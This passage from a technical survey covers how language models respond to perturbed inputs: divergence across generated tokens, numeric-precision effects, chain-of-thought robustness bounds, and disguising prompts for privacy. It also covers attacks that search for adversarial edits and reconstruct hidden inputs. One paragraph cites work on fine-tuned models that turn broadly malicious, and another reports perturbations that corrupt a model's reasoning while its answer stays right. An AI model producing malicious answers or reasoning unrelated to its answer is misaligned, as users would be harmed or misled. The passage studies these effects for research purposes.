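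Shuffling mostly spread attention more widely, while random characters tended to concentrate it, perhaps on sinks and other positions that the corruption had left intact. Removing two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the original under random characters. Under shuffling, however, removing the heads whose attention had changed most tended to make the output worse. Attention patterns alone therefore don't show whether a head that reacts strongly to a perturbation is spreading the damage or limiting it.

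To locate the damage, Chan and colleagues restored one head's output at a time to its value from the clean run. Restoring a head recovered more of the loss if the head tended to copy, that is, to raise the probability of the tokens it attended to. The correlation was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, and it remained after they controlled for the layer and the size of the head's weights. They do not claim that copying is the cause, because heads that copy may be influential in general.

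Neither model family was more robust to every perturbation. Replacing 30% of tokens at random raised the loss by 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but shuffling raised it by 0.30 more. The two families use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable. Within the GPT-2 family, model size hardly affected how much the output text changed. Replacing 30% of tokens at random changed it by 0.57 in the smallest model and 0.58 in the largest.

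Many more recent large language models still perform tasks well when their input is heavily corrupted. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found this when they shuffled the letters within nearly every word, and again in a separate test when they inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. This is compatible with the GPT-2 results, which concern wording and loss rather than correct answers.

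The distance that internal vectors move is also a weak guide to what the model will do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) appends one or a few random tokens to prompts for models that narrow fine-tuning has made broadly malicious. With 30 responses per prompt, the paper finds large changes in how malicious the answers are, but the distance the vectors move doesn't reliably predict these changes. An assessor who ranks perturbations by internal distance could therefore miss the ones that change the answers most.

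### When a failed search means little

Measured robustness often falls when the search is more thorough. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the robustness of several existing defences drops substantially under a stricter evaluation with full access to the model. An assessor can check for the same problem by doubling the number of steps, restarts or candidates. If the attack radius keeps shrinking or the success rate keeps rising, the search is not yet near its limit.

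Word searches are particularly weak when two words provide much the same evidence. In the review with "dull" and "tedious", replacing either word alone barely lowers the margin, so a search that drops every swap with a small effect would discard both and miss the pair that flips the label. Testing pairs among the leading candidates, or keeping several partly changed texts instead of only the best one, makes this less likely.

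Gradients can also fail completely. If a model rounds every embedding entry to one decimal place before using it, tiny changes to the embedding have no effect. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and the search never leaves its starting point, even though a flip may be 0.25 away. A saturated softmax causes a milder form of the problem. When a token has 99.99% of the weight, raising its score slightly changes that weight by only about a ten-thousandth of the increase.

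The gradient may be blocked if its norm is close to zero at most starting points, or if random steps find flips that the gradient search misses at the same budget. The clearest test is to raise the budget until it is large enough to turn the text into another text of the same length with a different label. A flip certainly exists within that budget, so a search that finds none is broken. The assessor can then compute gradients on a copy of the model without the rounding and confirm any flips on the original, or use a method that needs only the model's outputs.

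The opposite error is to count a flip that the model was right to make. In BERT's embedding space, Conti and colleagues list "embarrassed" and "proud" as the two nearest neighbours of "ashamed". Replacing "ashamed" with "proud" is a small movement in that space but can reverse the meaning of a review. Numbers were among the tokens that moved least. Changing a number is harmless in most film reviews, but it usually changes the answer to an arithmetic problem.

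A stable output can also be wrong if the edit changes the correct answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* changes single words in 50 programming problems, such as "max" to "min", so that a correct program must change too. A model that returns the same code for both versions would pass a test that only checks for unchanged outputs. The assessor therefore needs to decide before each run whether the edit should change the answer. If a program generated the replacements, someone has to read at least a sample of them to check this.

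## From one decision to a whole generated answer

A generated answer is a series of decisions, and greedy decoding adds each chosen token to the input for the next one. A guarantee for the first token does not cover the later ones. If a perturbation flips a single token, the model chooses every later token from a different prefix, and the margins along the original text no longer apply.

### Every step has to hold

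Let $r_t$ be the distance to the nearest change in the prompt that flips token $t$ when the tokens before it are the original ones. A perturbation smaller than $r_1$ leaves the first token unchanged. The second decision then follows the same prefix as before, so if the perturbation is also smaller than $r_2$, the second token stays too, and so on through all $T$ tokens. The radius for the whole text is

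$$r_{\text{text}} = \min_{1 \le t \le T} r_t.$$

The radius of a generated text is exactly the smallest radius among its steps, because any text that changes has a first changed token, and all the tokens before it are still the original ones. If four steps have radii of 0.40, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.31, the text has a radius of 0.02. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of minimum to certify several tokens at once, against an attacker who tampers with the training data rather than the prompt.

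The smallest certified radius across all generation steps is a lower bound on the radius for the whole text, and an attack radius found at any one step is an upper bound. Since an attacker needs to flip only one token, an assessor should start searching for attacks at the step where the gradient predicts the nearest flip.

An average or a low percentile can't replace the minimum margin. Du and Ma make this point about the 10th percentile, since about ten positions in a 100-token text have smaller margins. The minimum is also far below a typical margin. If margins were independent and followed Brett's estimate for Wikipedia text, the smallest of 128 would typically be about 0.007, compared with a median of about 1.

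### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of flipping. The chance that a 128-token text stays the same is

$$0.99^{128} \approx 0.28,$$

so only about 28% of texts survive unchanged, and half have diverged by token 69. To keep 90% of the texts unchanged, the risk per step would have to be about 0.08%.

This formula can work reasonably well for averages. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tests speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. In exact arithmetic the output would match ordinary greedy decoding, but checking several tokens together changes the rounding. With four tokens per check, 32% of 150 texts had diverged from the greedy output by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant risk of 0.6% per step gives 32% by token 64 and 54% by token 128. With 150 texts, the difference between 54% and 60% could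 be chance.

The assumption of independence is badly wrong for individual prompts. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compares 2,700 speculative outputs, nine for each of 300 prompts, with ordinary greedy text, and 161 (6%) differ. If each output had an independent 6% chance of differing, about 128 prompts would have diverged at least once. Only 45 did, because the same prompt tended to diverge at the same position, to the same token, whichever drafting method was used. The top two logits at these positions were at most 0.023 apart, and in 25 of 47 cases they were exactly equal. Only 1.1% of all positions had a gap of 0.023 or less.

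The risk is therefore concentrated at particular near-ties, and some texts contain more of them than others. Suppose half of all texts have a 2% risk at every step and the other half have none. The average risk is still 1%, but 54% of 128-token texts stay the same, rather than the 28% expected if every text had a 1% risk at each step. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 5.6% of positions in school mathematics problems had margins of at most 0.25, compared with 10.8% in a set of hard science questions. Divergence was more common on tasks with more of these positions. A changed prompt adds another form of dependence, because every step is conditioned on the same altered words.

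After the first flip, an assessor learns little about the original perturbation by comparing the two texts token by token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) treats the first differing token as the only one that matters, because one flip permanently separates the two sequences. The full prefixes do remain different, but the later wording can match again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the diverging outputs later shared a run of eight tokens with the original. The model can still attend to the earlier differences, so the texts may diverge again.

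### One model in two number formats

Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16 is a natural experiment in tiny perturbations, because only the rounding changes. Repeated runs within each format gave identical outputs, so random noise can't explain the differences between formats. Between 49% and 100% of texts changed, but the top of that range is misleading because it reflects a much larger disturbance than ordinary rounding. It comes from models in the Qwen family whose internal values became unstable in FP16 and sometimes weren't valid numbers.

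TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, is a better example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 59 of its 100 outputs diverged. Du and colleagues give a median margin of about $10^{-5}$ at the first differing token, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in outputs that agreed. (Since 30 of the 59 margins were exactly zero, the true median is zero.)

By the half-margin condition, a small disturbance can flip only decisions with small margins, so a large difference in margin between the two groups was expected. The disturbance itself was no larger where the outputs diverged, which is more informative. In the last transformer layer, the two formats' vectors were 1.02 apart on average in diverging cases and 1.14 apart in agreeing ones, so the groups could not have been distinguished by measuring only how far the internal vectors moved.

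Du and colleagues then tried a repair. Whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps, they recomputed only the final matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic. These are the shares of GSM8K outputs that were identical in both formats:

| Model | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
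| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

The results also depend on the hardware and the batch size. On a different GPU, the repair raised the share for Qwen2.5-3B from 30% to 50%. In a separate TinyLlama test, the gain was 17 percentage points when the model processed one prompt at a time, 7 with two or four, and zero with eight. Du and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes with the batch size and puts the model on yet another path.

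The threshold also has to match the size of the disturbance. When TinyLlama's final multiplication ran in a coarser 8-bit format, the 0.001 threshold caught only 3 of about 25,600 steps, while a threshold of 0.25 made all 100 outputs agree with the BF16 version. But when every linear layer used the 8-bit format, the repair gained only one point, because the error had already built up before the last layer. A changed prompt also acts through all the layers, so more precise arithmetic at the end can't undo its effect.

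Small differences also carry over from step to step, so two runs can be in different states even when their tokens so far are identical. In 25 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging outputs, recomputing the whole prefix gave the same token in both formats at the point of divergence. The tokens differed only when each run used the keys and values it had stored during earlier steps.

If every step carried the same independent risk, longer answers would diverge much more often. Outputs on GSM8K averaged about 170 tokens, and 41% of TinyLlama's were identical. At the same risk per token, only about 4% of its outputs would be identical at 606 tokens. On harder mathematics problems, where its outputs averaged that length, 44% of 50 were identical. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation predicts about 5% at 438 tokens, but 30% were identical. Du and colleagues conclude that divergence had levelled off at these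 lengths. However, the tasks also differ, and weak models often repeat themselves in long answers, which makes each next token easy to predict. The results rule out the constant-risk formula for these outputs, but they don't show that length is harmless in general.

### Different text, same result

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. TinyLlama's programs had the same test outcome in both formats in 100% of cases, although only 32% of the texts matched. This is weak evidence that the differences are harmless, because TinyLlama solved only 0.6% of the problems (one of 164). Two unrelated programmers who each solved 0.6% would have the same outcome on about 99% of problems, because both would nearly always fail.

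Qwen2.5-3B is a much better test, since it solved 50.0% of the problems in BF16 and 52.4% in FP16. At those rates, unrelated outcomes would agree only half the time, but 97.6% agreed, so low solve rates don't explain this result as they do TinyLlama's. Only 26.2% of the texts matched, which means about 121 programs changed, and only four of those had a different test outcome.

The same model was far less stable on GSM8K, where 19 of 100 answers switched between right and wrong. Roughly a quarter of the texts that changed also switched correctness, compared with about 3% on HumanEval. One likely reason is that many different programs can pass the same tests, while a mathematics answer needs one particular number. Digits were also over-represented by a factor of eight among the tokens that flipped.

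The prompt also matters. Llama-3.2-3B, given GSM8K problems in the chat format it was trained on, solved 66% of them, and only 2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. A perturbation that changes most of the text can therefore change a fifth of the results or almost none.

The position of the first flip also affects how much of the answer can change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that at higher precision, the remaining divergences typically came much later in the text and did less harm to the final answer. A late flip can still be serious if it changes the final number.

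### Do longer chains of reasoning damp a perturbation?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an error more steps in which to fade or grow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each reasoning step as a function of two vectors: the result of the previous step, $h_{k-1}$, and the question, $x$. The chain starts from $h_0 = 0$ and continues with $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$. They assume that a step stretches changes in $h$ by at most $\gamma$ and changes in $x$ by at most $C$. If the question moves by $\delta$ and $e_k$ is the resulting movement after step $k$, then

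$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + C\|\delta\|.$$

When $\gamma < 1$, the old error shrinks at each step, but the model reads the perturbed question again and adds new error. Repeating the inequality for $K$ steps gives their Theorem 1, which can be rearranged as

$$e_K \le \left[\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^K\left(\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - A\right)\right]\|\delta\|.$$

The constant $A$ is the largest possible ratio of $e_1$ to $\|\delta\|$ at the first step. As $K$ grows, the bound approaches $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$. If the answer can move by up to $R$ and remain acceptable, a perturbation no larger than $R(1-\gamma)/C$ is safe in the limit of a very long chain.

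Wang and colleagues conclude that longer chains reduce the effect of a perturbation but can't eliminate it. Neither claim follows from the theorem. The bound falls with $K$ only if $A$ is larger than $C/(1-\gamma)$, but both runs start from the same $h_0$, so all the error after the first step comes from the question, and $A$ is at most $C$. The bound therefore never falls as the chain gets longer. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it is $1.5\|\delta\|$ for one step, $1.75\|\delta\|$ for two, and approaches $2\|\delta\|$. A positive upper bound also doesn't prove that any error remains, because the true error can be zero.

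The theorem shows that errors stay bounded if $\gamma < 1$, but that assumption is hard to satisfy for real text. The model passes its reasoning on as tokens, and when the top tokens are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change can produce a different token, so no finite $\gamma$ bounds the effect of that step. Away from ties, a small change leaves the chosen token the same and so doesn't appear in the visible text.

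To connect the constants to attention, Wang and colleagues analyze a single attention layer without the softmax, called linear self-attention. They let the residual connection keep a fraction $\eta$ of its input. If the question vector has length at most $R_x$ and the reasoning vector has length at most $R_h$, their bounds have the form

$$C \le \eta + cR_h^2, \qquad \gamma \le \sqrt{\eta^2 + 4c^2R_x^2R_h^2},$$

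where $c$ depends on the training data. Longer vectors raise both constants. With $\eta = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and both lengths equal to 1, the tolerable perturbation for a very long chain is $0.77R$. Doubling both lengths cuts it to $0.06R$, and if the product of the lengths exceeds about 4.3, the bound on $\gamma$ passes 1 and the guarantee disappears.

Their experiments used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three benchmarks, and 11 to 29 prompts for each combination. They scored how widely the answers to a question varied, from 0 if all were the same to 1 if all were different. The score generally fell as the number of reasoning steps increased, then levelled off in a test with up to 16 requested steps. It rose with the distance between the prompts' embeddings (a correlation of 0.62) and with the length of the input vector (0.51), but only weakly with the length of the hidden state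 (0.23).

The link with the number of steps could have other causes. Stronger models tend to write more steps and also answer more consistently. Asking for a set number of steps should help separate the effect of step count from that of model strength, but the models didn't always write the number requested, so Wang and colleagues sorted the answers by the number of steps actually written.

A comparison between two related models is more convincing. Given the same prompts, Llama-3.1-8B solved 28.1% of a graduate-level science benchmark, and a version trained for long reasoning solved 30.0%. The variation score dropped from 0.470 in the original to 0.404 in the reasoning version. Higher accuracy can't explain much of that drop, though the training differed in other ways too.

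### Right answers with corrupted reasoning

A stable final answer doesn't guarantee stable reasoning. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for perturbations that damage the reasoning and leave the answer correct. They had the model give its answer first and then explain it. Their search moves the embeddings of the question to maximize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reasoning}} - \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{answer}},$$

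where each $\mathcal L$ measures how far the model's predictions for that part have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts by length. The search takes five gradient steps and keeps each embedding entry within a budget too small to turn one token into another. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then judges whether the new reasoning is wrong.

The table gives results for GSM8K and for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. All figures are shares of the questions the model originally answered correctly.

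| Model | GSM8K: right answer, wrong reasoning | StrategyQA: right answer, wrong reasoning | StrategyQA: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | 29.7% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 13.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 6.4% | 33.1% | 56.9% |

The highest rates are on StrategyQA, where a guess is often right. After the perturbation, DeepSeek-R1-7B was still right on only 43% of the questions it had answered correctly before, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of its right answers with wrong reasoning may therefore be lucky guesses by a model that no longer processed the question correctly.

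Lucky guesses are much less likely on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. But without room to reason first, the models solved only 10% to 25% of the problems to begin with. Mistral's 18.5% is about 28 problems.

Jiang and colleagues also tested inserting real tokens into each question, enough to lengthen it by a fifth. Llama-3-8B gave right answers with wrong reasoning on 14.7% of the GSM8K problems when their search chose the tokens and on 10.0% when the tokens were random, so much of the effect occurs without the search.

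The model answers before it writes its reasoning, so the reasoning can't have produced the answer. The experiments show that the explanation can break down while the answer stays correct. They don't show that a model ignores its reasoning when it reasons first.

### Measuring a whole answer

An assessor can combine four measurements in one procedure:

1. Measure the rounding noise by repeating the original prompt, this time comparing whole answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* does this by changing only the random seed, which should have no effect on greedy decoding.
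2. Generate an answer from the perturbed prompt and record the **first divergence**, the position of the first token that differs. The marker that ends the text counts as a token.
3. Give the model the perturbed prompt followed by the original answer. At each position, record the original token's lead $m_t$ over its strongest rival. The share of positions where $m_t$ is positive is the **agreement on the same prefix**.
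4. Record the **smallest margin** along the path, the lowest $m_t$.
5. Compare the **task result** of the two freely generated answers, for example by running the tests or extracting the final number, and count changes in both directions.

Step 3 is necessary because comparing two independently generated texts position by position exaggerates the difference. If the perturbed answer only adds "So" at the start, almost every later token is in a different place. Feeding both runs the same prefix avoids this and takes only one pass through the model. The first position where $m_t$ is negative should match the first divergence from step 2. If it doesn't, the cause is probably a near-tie between tokens, because rounding differs between one long pass and token-by-token generation.

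These made-up results for a 100-token program, which originally passes its tests, show why one measurement isn't enough:

| Perturbation | First divergence | Agreement on the same prefix | Smallest margin | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% | 1.5 | pass |
| B | none | 100% | 0.01 | pass |
| C | token 12 | 99% | −0.02 | pass |
| D | token 12 | 70% | −6.0 | fail |

A and B produce the same text, but a slight change in rounding could alter the text under B. C and D diverge at the same token, but C changes only one choice between nearly tied tokens and the program still works, whereas D changes the model's preferred token at 30 positions, one of them by a wide margin.

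When summarizing results over many prompts, an assessor should report the share of changed texts together with the length limit, because that share nearly doubled between tokens 64 and 128 in *Vega-Fafnir*. The assessor should also report the solve rate alongside agreement on task results, because otherwise a model that fails every task will look perfectly robust.

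## Disguising inputs while keeping the output useful

Stability can also protect the person who writes the prompt. Suppose a hospital wants a remote language model to summarize patient notes but doesn't want the model's operator to read them. The hospital's computer, the client, can swap words before sending the text, or send altered embeddings if the server accepts them. Either change must keep the output useful and hide the original words from an operator who runs the model correctly but stores and studies everything the client sends. Both are possible at once because the input can change a lot in some directions with little effect on the output.

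### Distance-based differential privacy

Random word swaps can come with a formal guarantee. Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, define it for a random mechanism $M$ that turns one word into another. For any two words $w$ and $w'$ and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(w) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(w,w')}\, \Pr[M(w') \in S].$$

Whatever word the operator receives, it is at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$ times as likely to come from one original as from another. Here $d$ is the distance between the two originals, usually between their embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more privacy. Similar words are hard to tell apart, while distant ones may be easy. (Ordinary local differential privacy, the older definition, uses the same limit $e^\varepsilon$ for every pair.)

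For example, a client might replace "flu" with "cold", "cough" or "cancer", which are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from it. The client picks each replacement $v$ for a word $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon d(w,v)/2}$, where $d(w,v)$ is the distance between the two words. The word "asthma" is at distance 1 from "flu", and its distances to the same three replacements are 2, 1 and 3.

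| Original word | Budget | "cold" | "cough" | "cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| asthma | 1 | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% |
| flu | 4 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| asthma | 4 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |

With a budget of 1, "cold" is 1.65 times as likely to come from "flu" as from "asthma", within the limit of $e^1 \approx 2.72$. With a budget of 4, the ratio is 7.4 and the limit is 55. The larger budget preserves more meaning because the closest neighbour is usually chosen, but this also makes the original word easier to guess.

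The limits for each word multiply over a text. If two prompts differ in ten words, each by a distance of 1, a budget of 1 per word allows a ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### OSNIP

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OSNIP*, alter embeddings instead of words. A trusted third party trains a small network, the encryptor, using gradients from the server's model. The client then runs the encryptor on its own machine and sends the result, and the server's model stays as it was. For an embedding $h$, the encryptor should produce a $z$ that satisfies two conditions:

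$$d_P\big(f(h), f(z)\big) \le \delta, \qquad |\cos(h,z)| \le \epsilon.$$

The left condition keeps the model's output distribution $f$ nearly the same, and the right one makes $z$ nearly orthogonal to $h$. Here $\epsilon$ is a limit on the cosine, not a privacy budget. The encryptor also rescales $z$ to the length of $h$, because a different length would disturb the attention scores.

Cao and colleagues prove that such a $z$ exists under one assumption. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all directions that preserve the output. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2e^{-(d-2)\epsilon^2/2}$ of all directions have a cosine with $h$ outside the limit. If $\alpha$ is larger than that, some output-preserving direction must lie within the limit. For $d = 4096$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the condition is

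$$\alpha > 2e^{-4094 \times 0.01/2} = 2e^{-20.47} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The theorem requires a share of only a few billionths, but it assumes this share rather than deriving it. The share is also hard to measure, because ruling out one this small with 95% confidence would take over a billion random directions. In a control experiment by Cao and colleagues, random noise as large as OSNIP's perturbation did lasting damage to the model's internal vectors, so output-preserving directions may be very rare. The trained encryptor is better evidence than the theorem that a suitable $z$ exists, since any example that meets both conditions proves it.

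The basic training loss has one part for each condition:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(z)\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ |\cos(h,z)| - \epsilon\big).$$

Once the cosine is within the limit, the privacy term is zero and training aims only to improve the output. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises during roughly the first thousand steps, and drops whenever the KL divergence gets too large.

With only these two parts, anyone who had the encryptor could run the whole vocabulary through it and look up each $z$. The encryptor therefore also takes a secret user key, and an extra loss term pushes apart the outputs for different keys.

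The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the success of two attacks.

| Model | Accuracy, plain / disguised | Perplexity, plain / disguised | Nearest-neighbour attack | Vocabulary matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% / 74.8% | 6.73 / 6.94 | 0.0% | 19–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% / 70.8% | 7.59 / 7.69 | 0.0% | 13–39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.7% / 58.8% | 9.63 / 12.58 | 2.1% | 24–45% |
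| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.3% / 48.0% | 8.63 / 11.27 | 6.6% | 19–50% |

The nearest-neighbour attack succeeds if the original token is among the ten closest to $z$ in the vocabulary. Its failure is weak evidence of privacy, because the encryptor was trained to put $z$ far from $h$. Vocabulary matching is a better test. The server tries candidate tokens one position at a time and keeps the one whose internal vector is closest to the vector it observed. Excluding common words such as "the", the success rate is 5% to 18% depending on the layer, and an attacker can pick the best layer. Cao and colleagues consider this low, but a single name or diagnosis may be all the server's operator needs.

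Some of this leakage seems built into the method. The model still gets the answer right because the disguised vectors move back towards the clean ones in deeper layers, and the server computes those layers. The server also generates the answer and can therefore read it. However well $z$ hides the words, the operator can learn much of what was in the patient notes from a good summary of them.

Methods that swap words did far worse on these benchmarks. Cape, for example, scored 40.2% with Qwen3-14B, and the nearest-neighbour attack recovered 33% of the tokens. But Cape has a formal privacy guarantee, with a budget of 14, whereas Cao and colleagues define distance-based privacy without proving that OSNIP satisfies it.

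### More noise for less important tokens

Treating all tokens alike wastes noise on harmless words and ruins words the task needs. Tian and colleagues sort tokens into four groups by two criteria. A token is sensitive if software for finding names, places, organizations and identifying numbers flags it, and important if its embedding is similar enough to that of the question. Their suggested budgets are:

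| | Important to the task | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 shares | 1 share |
| Not sensitive | 4 shares | 3 shares |

STAMP rotates the token's embedding in a random direction and sends the vocabulary word closest to the result. A larger budget makes the rotation smaller. The output is text, so any server can use it.

Tian and colleagues tested five sets of budgets. With budgets of 150, 50, 450 and 350 for the groups (sensitive groups first), a news topic classifier was 54% accurate. With 350, 250, 650 and 550, it was 80% accurate, compared with 92% on the original text. For question answering, similarity to the correct answer rose from 0.39 to 0.83, close to the 0.84 for the original text.

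The paper reports no reconstruction attack, so the budgets are its only evidence of privacy. Formally, they guarantee almost nothing. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so even a budget of 50 allows a likelihood ratio of $e^{71}$, or about $10^{31}$. The noise is much stronger than this bound suggests. In 768 dimensions, a budget of 50 leaves an average cosine of only about 0.07 between the old and new directions, so the replacement is nearly random. At 450 the cosine is about 0.46, and many words should survive. In a sample restaurant review with an average budget of about 540, most of the original wording survived after a language model had repaired the grammar.

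STAMP also beat ordinary Laplace noise by a wide margin at equal budgets, but I expect they would perform similarly if both started from embeddings of length 1.

At a budget of 450, Laplace noise gives a cosine similarity of about 0.51, slightly better than STAMP's 0.46. The gap may therefore come from how the experiment scaled the noise or the embeddings.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, protect the private texts that a user sends for fine-tuning, not prompts. The user's device runs the first few layers and adds noise to the resulting vectors. It first searches for a shift $p^*$ that makes each token look less like its nearest neighbours and more like tokens three steps away, the neighbours of its neighbours' neighbours. It then draws random noise centred on that shift, with a scale that depends on the token's importance. These are the results for Llama-3 on film reviews,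 where the attack tries to recover the input tokens:

| Budget | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

A separate test with RoBERTa, a smaller model, isolates the effect of weighting the noise by importance. Distance-based noise alone gave 88.1% accuracy and 11.8% attack success. Adding the weighting was a good trade, since it raised accuracy by 3.4 points to 91.5% and attack success by only 0.9 points to 12.7%.

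The printed noise formula doesn't match this description, though. It gives the noise a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,\|p - p^*\|}{S\,\Delta}\right), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-I}},$$

where $I$ is the token's importance and $\Delta$ is a constant for the model. A larger $S$ means more noise, and $S$ grows with importance. A token with $I = 2$ would get over seven times as much noise as one with $I = -2$, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues intend. Changing the sign of $I$ would fix this.

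The formal guarantee fails if the noise scale depends on the secret token. Suppose the noise density falls by a factor of $e^{10}$ per unit of distance for one token and $e^{20}$ for another. The ratio of the two densities then grows without limit as a vector gets farther from both tokens, so a distant vector points strongly to the token with the wider noise. Distance-based privacy requires that ratio to be bounded. STAMP avoids the problem by limiting its guarantee to tokens in the same group.

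### NOIR and the problem of code

Code generation tolerates fewer token errors than sentiment classification, because one wrong token can break a program. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the tokens and changes their representations. The client runs the first block and the last four blocks of an open model, and the cloud runs the blocks in between. The finished code appears only on the client's machine, which prevents the answer from leaking information to the cloud, as it can with OSNIP.

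The client randomizes each vocabulary token's embedding once and reuses the result. Earlier methods drew new noise each time a token appeared, so one variable name could have several embeddings in the same program. The client also secretly shuffles the tokenizer's numbering, because the gradients exchanged during fine-tuning would otherwise reveal the tokens. It then fine-tunes its own blocks to work with the new embeddings.

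For each entry of an embedding, the client keeps the original value with probability

$$p = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + |V| - 1}$$

and otherwise takes the value from another token, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting noise negligible, but their formulas imply the opposite. They require $\beta$ to be no larger than the budget per entry, which is $13/4096 \approx 0.003$ in a typical setting. With 32,000 tokens, $p$ is then about 1 in 32,000, and a token keeps on average 0.13 of its 4,096 entries. The new embeddings are practically random, so the client's blocks have to learn them from scratch. That would explain why training data matters so much. With the budget fixed at 13, CodeQwen1.5-7B solved 39.2% of the problems in MBPP, a Python benchmark, after training on 18,000 examples and 59.3% after training on 376,000.

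With the larger training set and a budget of 27, NOIR solved 65.2%, compared with 67.9% for a fine-tuned model without the disguise. The reconstruction attacks had a success rate of about zero, whereas they recovered the gist of 99% of the programs generated by an undisguised CodeLlama-7B. An attack counts as a success only if the word overlap passes a threshold, so recovering a password in an otherwise garbled text would count as a failure. By a stricter measure, the names of packages, variables and functions leaked in 98% of cases without NOIR and in 3.8% with it.

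### Testing the claims

Average accuracy hides changed answers here too. OSNIP slightly raises Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy over ten benchmarks, from 47.3% to 48.0%, but it also raises perplexity by 31%. The whole gain comes from one sentiment benchmark, where accuracy rises from 58.0% to 73.3%, so many answers there must have changed. On the other nine, average accuracy falls from 46.1% to 45.2%.

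Relative scores can also make a method look better than it is. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of every four tokens, adds noise, and trains the server's model to read the result. It reports 95.6% task accuracy on a legal benchmark, but that figure is the accuracy with noise (90.5%) divided by the accuracy without it (94.7%). Over three medical and legal benchmarks, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 73.1%, still much better than the 27.5% from noisy word replacement at a matched budget. In one example, an attacker's reconstruction described a 27-year-old man with pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma, but got the prompt's structure and final question right.

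Orthogonality by itself doesn't hide an input from someone who knows the mapping. For example, turning every vector $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$ makes it exactly orthogonal to the original, but anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. OSNIP's tests show that its protection also depends on secrecy. An attacker with the encryptor recovered 100% of the tokens when there was no key, when training omitted the term that separates keys, or when the attacker had the right key. With a wrong key, the attacker recovered none.

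A more capable attacker could use the encryptor to produce unlimited examples under random keys, then train a network on them to predict the token from $z$ alone, without guessing a key. Cao and colleagues argue that keys make this harder, but they don't report testing it. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how PrivTune perturbs the vectors, which is a weak assumption for a published method. Tian and colleagues make the safer assumption that the attacker knows everything except the original text and the random draws.

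If the client draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can average 100 copies of the same vector to cut the noise to a tenth. The formal privacy budgets also add up, so eight releases of one token at a budget of 10 use a total budget of 80. In PrivTune, the attack on a single release succeeded 51% of the time at a budget of 80, compared with 8% at a budget of 10.

Reusing the same noise prevents an attacker from averaging it out, but it creates a pattern that can be exploited, just as readers solve a newspaper cryptogram by finding the most frequent symbols. OSNIP with a fixed key could have this weakness if the encryptor handles each token separately. In NOIR, the client's first block mixes in context and position before anything reaches the cloud, so a repeated word no longer gives identical vectors. Frequency attacks on NOIR recovered only words from the fixed prompt template, such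 as "Write" and "Python". A stronger version that used position was stopped by adding up to eight random characters to the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues exclude employees who collude with the cloud, but such an employee could supply matching pairs of prompts and vectors, which could reveal the encoding.

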